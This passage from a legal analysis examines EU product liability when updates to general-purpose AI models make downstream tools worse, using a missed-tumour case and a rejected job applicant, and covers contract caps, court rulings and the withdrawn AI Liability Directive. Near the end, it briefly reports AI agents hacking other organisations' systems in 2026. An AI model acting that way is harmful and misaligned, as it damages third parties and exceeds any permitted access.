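- a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification

A manufacturer has control if it integrates a component, consents to someone else supplying or updating one, or can itself supply updates to the product. The preamble gives the example of a smart television sold as including another company's video app. The television's manufacturer remains liable for a defect in the app even if the defect arises after the sale.

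A vendor whose tool requests a model by its general name, rather than by a numbered version, has accepted that the model will change. If the vendor chose a numbered version and the model provider sent its requests to another version, the vendor could argue that it never agreed to the change. The argument would probably fail, because the vendor connected its tool to a service that it knew someone else could change, and it can still update the tool.

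A vendor that keeps an old model can still be liable if the model has a dangerous flaw that an update would have fixed. But a tool is not defective merely because a better model exists.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service becomes liable as its manufacturer. A hospital group could become liable this way if it fine-tuned a tool's model without the vendor's consent and supplied the result to its clinics. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part its changes did not affect.

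### A patient injured after an update

Suppose a vendor launches a tool in 2027 that uses another company's GPAI model to look for lung tumours in scans. The provider then updates the model. The tool now misses 12 of every 100 early tumours instead of 5, but it raises fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy hardly changes. The tool marks one patient's scan as clear, a radiologist agrees, and doctors find the tumour eight months later, when it is much harder to treat.

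The patient has to prove an injury, a defect and a causal link between them. The patient can sue the vendor without identifying the faulty component or knowing that anyone updated it.

| | Claim against the vendor | Claim against the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| What must be defective | The tool | The model, which must also have made the tool defective |
| Does the patient have to prove carelessness? | No | No |
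| Likely main defence | The old version would have missed this tumour too | The problem lies in the design of the tool |

The tool is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed tumour doesn't prove a defect, because no diagnostic test finds everything. But if the vendor promised in its instructions that the tool would find 95% of early tumours and it now finds 88%, the patient has a strong argument that it is defective.

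The patient will need the vendor's records to establish those figures. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. This could include test results from before and after the update and logs showing the model version. The vendor may also have to compile its data into a new document. However, the directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so a patient who wants the model provider's own test results may have to sue that company as well.

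The court presumes that the product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Clearing every scan would be an obvious malfunction, but missing 12 tumours in 100 probably would not. For medical products, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply only from August 2028. Until then, a patient who argues that the product broke safety rules would mainly have to rely on medical device law.

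**Causal link.** If the tool is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. A late diagnosis, for example, is typical of a tool that misses too many tumours.

The vendor can rebut this presumption. If the new version misses every tumour that the old one missed, then 5 of the 12 patients with missed tumours would have received a wrong result anyway. The other seven (58%) received one only because of the update. The vendor could run this patient's scan through the old version to find out which group the patient is in. If the model provider has retired that version, nobody can run the test, which hurts the vendor because it has to rebut the presumption.

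If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that it is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a relevant factor, and patients don't have to explain how the AI works. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make this rule easier to invoke, although member states generally can't deviate from the directive.

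The vendor could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the vendor controlled the tool. This defence seems hopeless, because an ordinary comparison of the two versions on enough scans would have revealed the defect. Finland doesn't allow this defence. The radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce the vendor's liability either, though the hospital may also be liable under national law.

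The claim against the model provider is harder. It isn't clear what safety the public can expect from a general-purpose model, and the update may have improved most of its other abilities. The provider is also not liable if the defect results from the tool's design. The provider could argue that the vendor's instructions suited only the old version and that the vendor should have tested the new one. This defence is good if the provider announced the update and left time for testing, but much weaker if it advertised the model for reading scans and changed it without notice.

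The directive also covers some harm that the AI Act handles badly. In CERRE's hospital example, an update to one vendor's risk score made another vendor's ward alarm less reliable, although the alarm had arguably not been modified. Under the directive, a court has to consider the foreseeable effects of connected products and whether a product meant to prevent harm does so. It could therefore find the alarm defective.

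### Recourse and contract terms

If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either. If the vendor pays, it can seek a contribution from the model provider under national law, but it has to establish that the model provider was liable too. It may need much the same evidence about the model as the patient would have needed, and the directive's presumptions are less certain to help the vendor.

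No contract can limit what either company owes the patient, but a contract between the companies can decide which of them bears the loss. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic capped most liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Their indemnities (promises to cover a customer's losses from other people's claims) mainly covered intellectual property, not injuries. If the vendor paid €60,000 a year for the model and the update injured five patients, who each received €400,000, such a cap would let the vendor recover at most €60,000 of the €2 million, or 3%.

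Whether the cap holds depends on the national law that governs the contract. The directive lets manufacturers agree not to seek recourse against small companies whose software they use. It otherwise leaves recourse to national law, so a large provider's cap is probably valid unless that law forbids it, although the rule for small companies could imply that large ones may not make such agreements. The rule does not protect a small vendor that buys from a large provider.

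Terms on high-risk use have a similar effect. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and medicine without human review. A vendor that broke such a rule would find it harder to recover money from the provider. The patient never agreed to the policy, so it can't remove the patient's rights, though the provider might cite the policy as evidence that it could not reasonably have foreseen the use.

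Companies have more freedom to shift purely financial losses, which the directive does not cover. JPMorgan leaves the losses caused by its AI agent with the customer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

### A rejected job applicant

After an update, the screening tool might reject an applicant from group B whom the old version would have recommended for an interview. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely economic losses do not by themselves trigger liability. A medically recognised psychological illness counts as an injury, but few rejected applicants could prove that a defective tool had caused one.

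**Discrimination law.** EU equality law prohibits discrimination in recruitment on grounds such as sex, ethnicity, age and disability, including unintended disadvantages that the employer cannot justify. Applicants normally bring the claim against the employer. If they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. Those facts are hard for applicants to find. The vendor may have a file showing that accuracy for group B fell from 90% to 86%, but the applicant probably doesn't know that the file, or even the tool, exists. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right under EU law to learn whether the employer hired somebody else, though a refusal to give any information can count as evidence. Compensation may also be modest. In Germany, applicants who would not have got the job anyway can receive at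 most three months' salary for the discrimination.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can claim compensation for financial loss or distress only if an organisation caused it by breaking the regulation. Using a less accurate model is not automatically a breach. A stronger claim might rest on the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a CV score that largely determines who gets an interview.

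Under national tort law, the applicant would generally have to prove that the vendor was at fault, and some countries restrict claims for purely economic losses. A vendor that skipped testing after an announced update was arguably careless. If the model provider changed the model without notice and the vendor had taken reasonable precautions, the applicant would probably get nothing from the vendor, although a patient injured in the same circumstances could still win.

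### Court decisions

Courts in North America have begun to decide who is legally responsible for AI products. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) cites two decisions from 2024. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of software for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. The ruling suggests that vendors may be directly liable to applicants under US law, although the court did not find that Workday had discriminated.

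A 2025 ruling in Florida is closer to the model provider's situation. A mother had sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge let her pursue the theory that Google was liable as the maker of a component of the chatbot. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether the component was defective. None of these three cases depended on a model update.

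### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault-based claims easier. Courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and would have presumed a causal link under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) noted that the directive would have helped people whom AI had discriminated against in recruitment, among others.

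The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It published the formal withdrawal on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The February announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation of AI. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), American opposition may have played a part, but the proposal's prospects were already poor.

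The main argument for the proposal was that victims struggle to prove what a company did wrong when the technology is complex and opaque. Liability can also encourage companies to keep better records. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argues that liability should be the main way of regulating AI, because firms facing claims would need to know what data had gone into their systems and how to retrain them. A vendor that might have to explain a rejection in court would have a reason to record every model version.

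Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have led to different rules across the EU (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). But national tort laws already differ, and withdrawing the proposal left those differences in place.

The European Parliament returned to the subject in October 2026, after AI agents hacked other organisations' systems. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Commission defended the withdrawal, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares,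 2026).

Kokalari's reply doesn't help the rejected applicant, because the AI Act contains no right to compensation. The withdrawn proposal would have helped only partly. It still required fault, so an applicant would have had no claim against a careful vendor that could not have known about the update.
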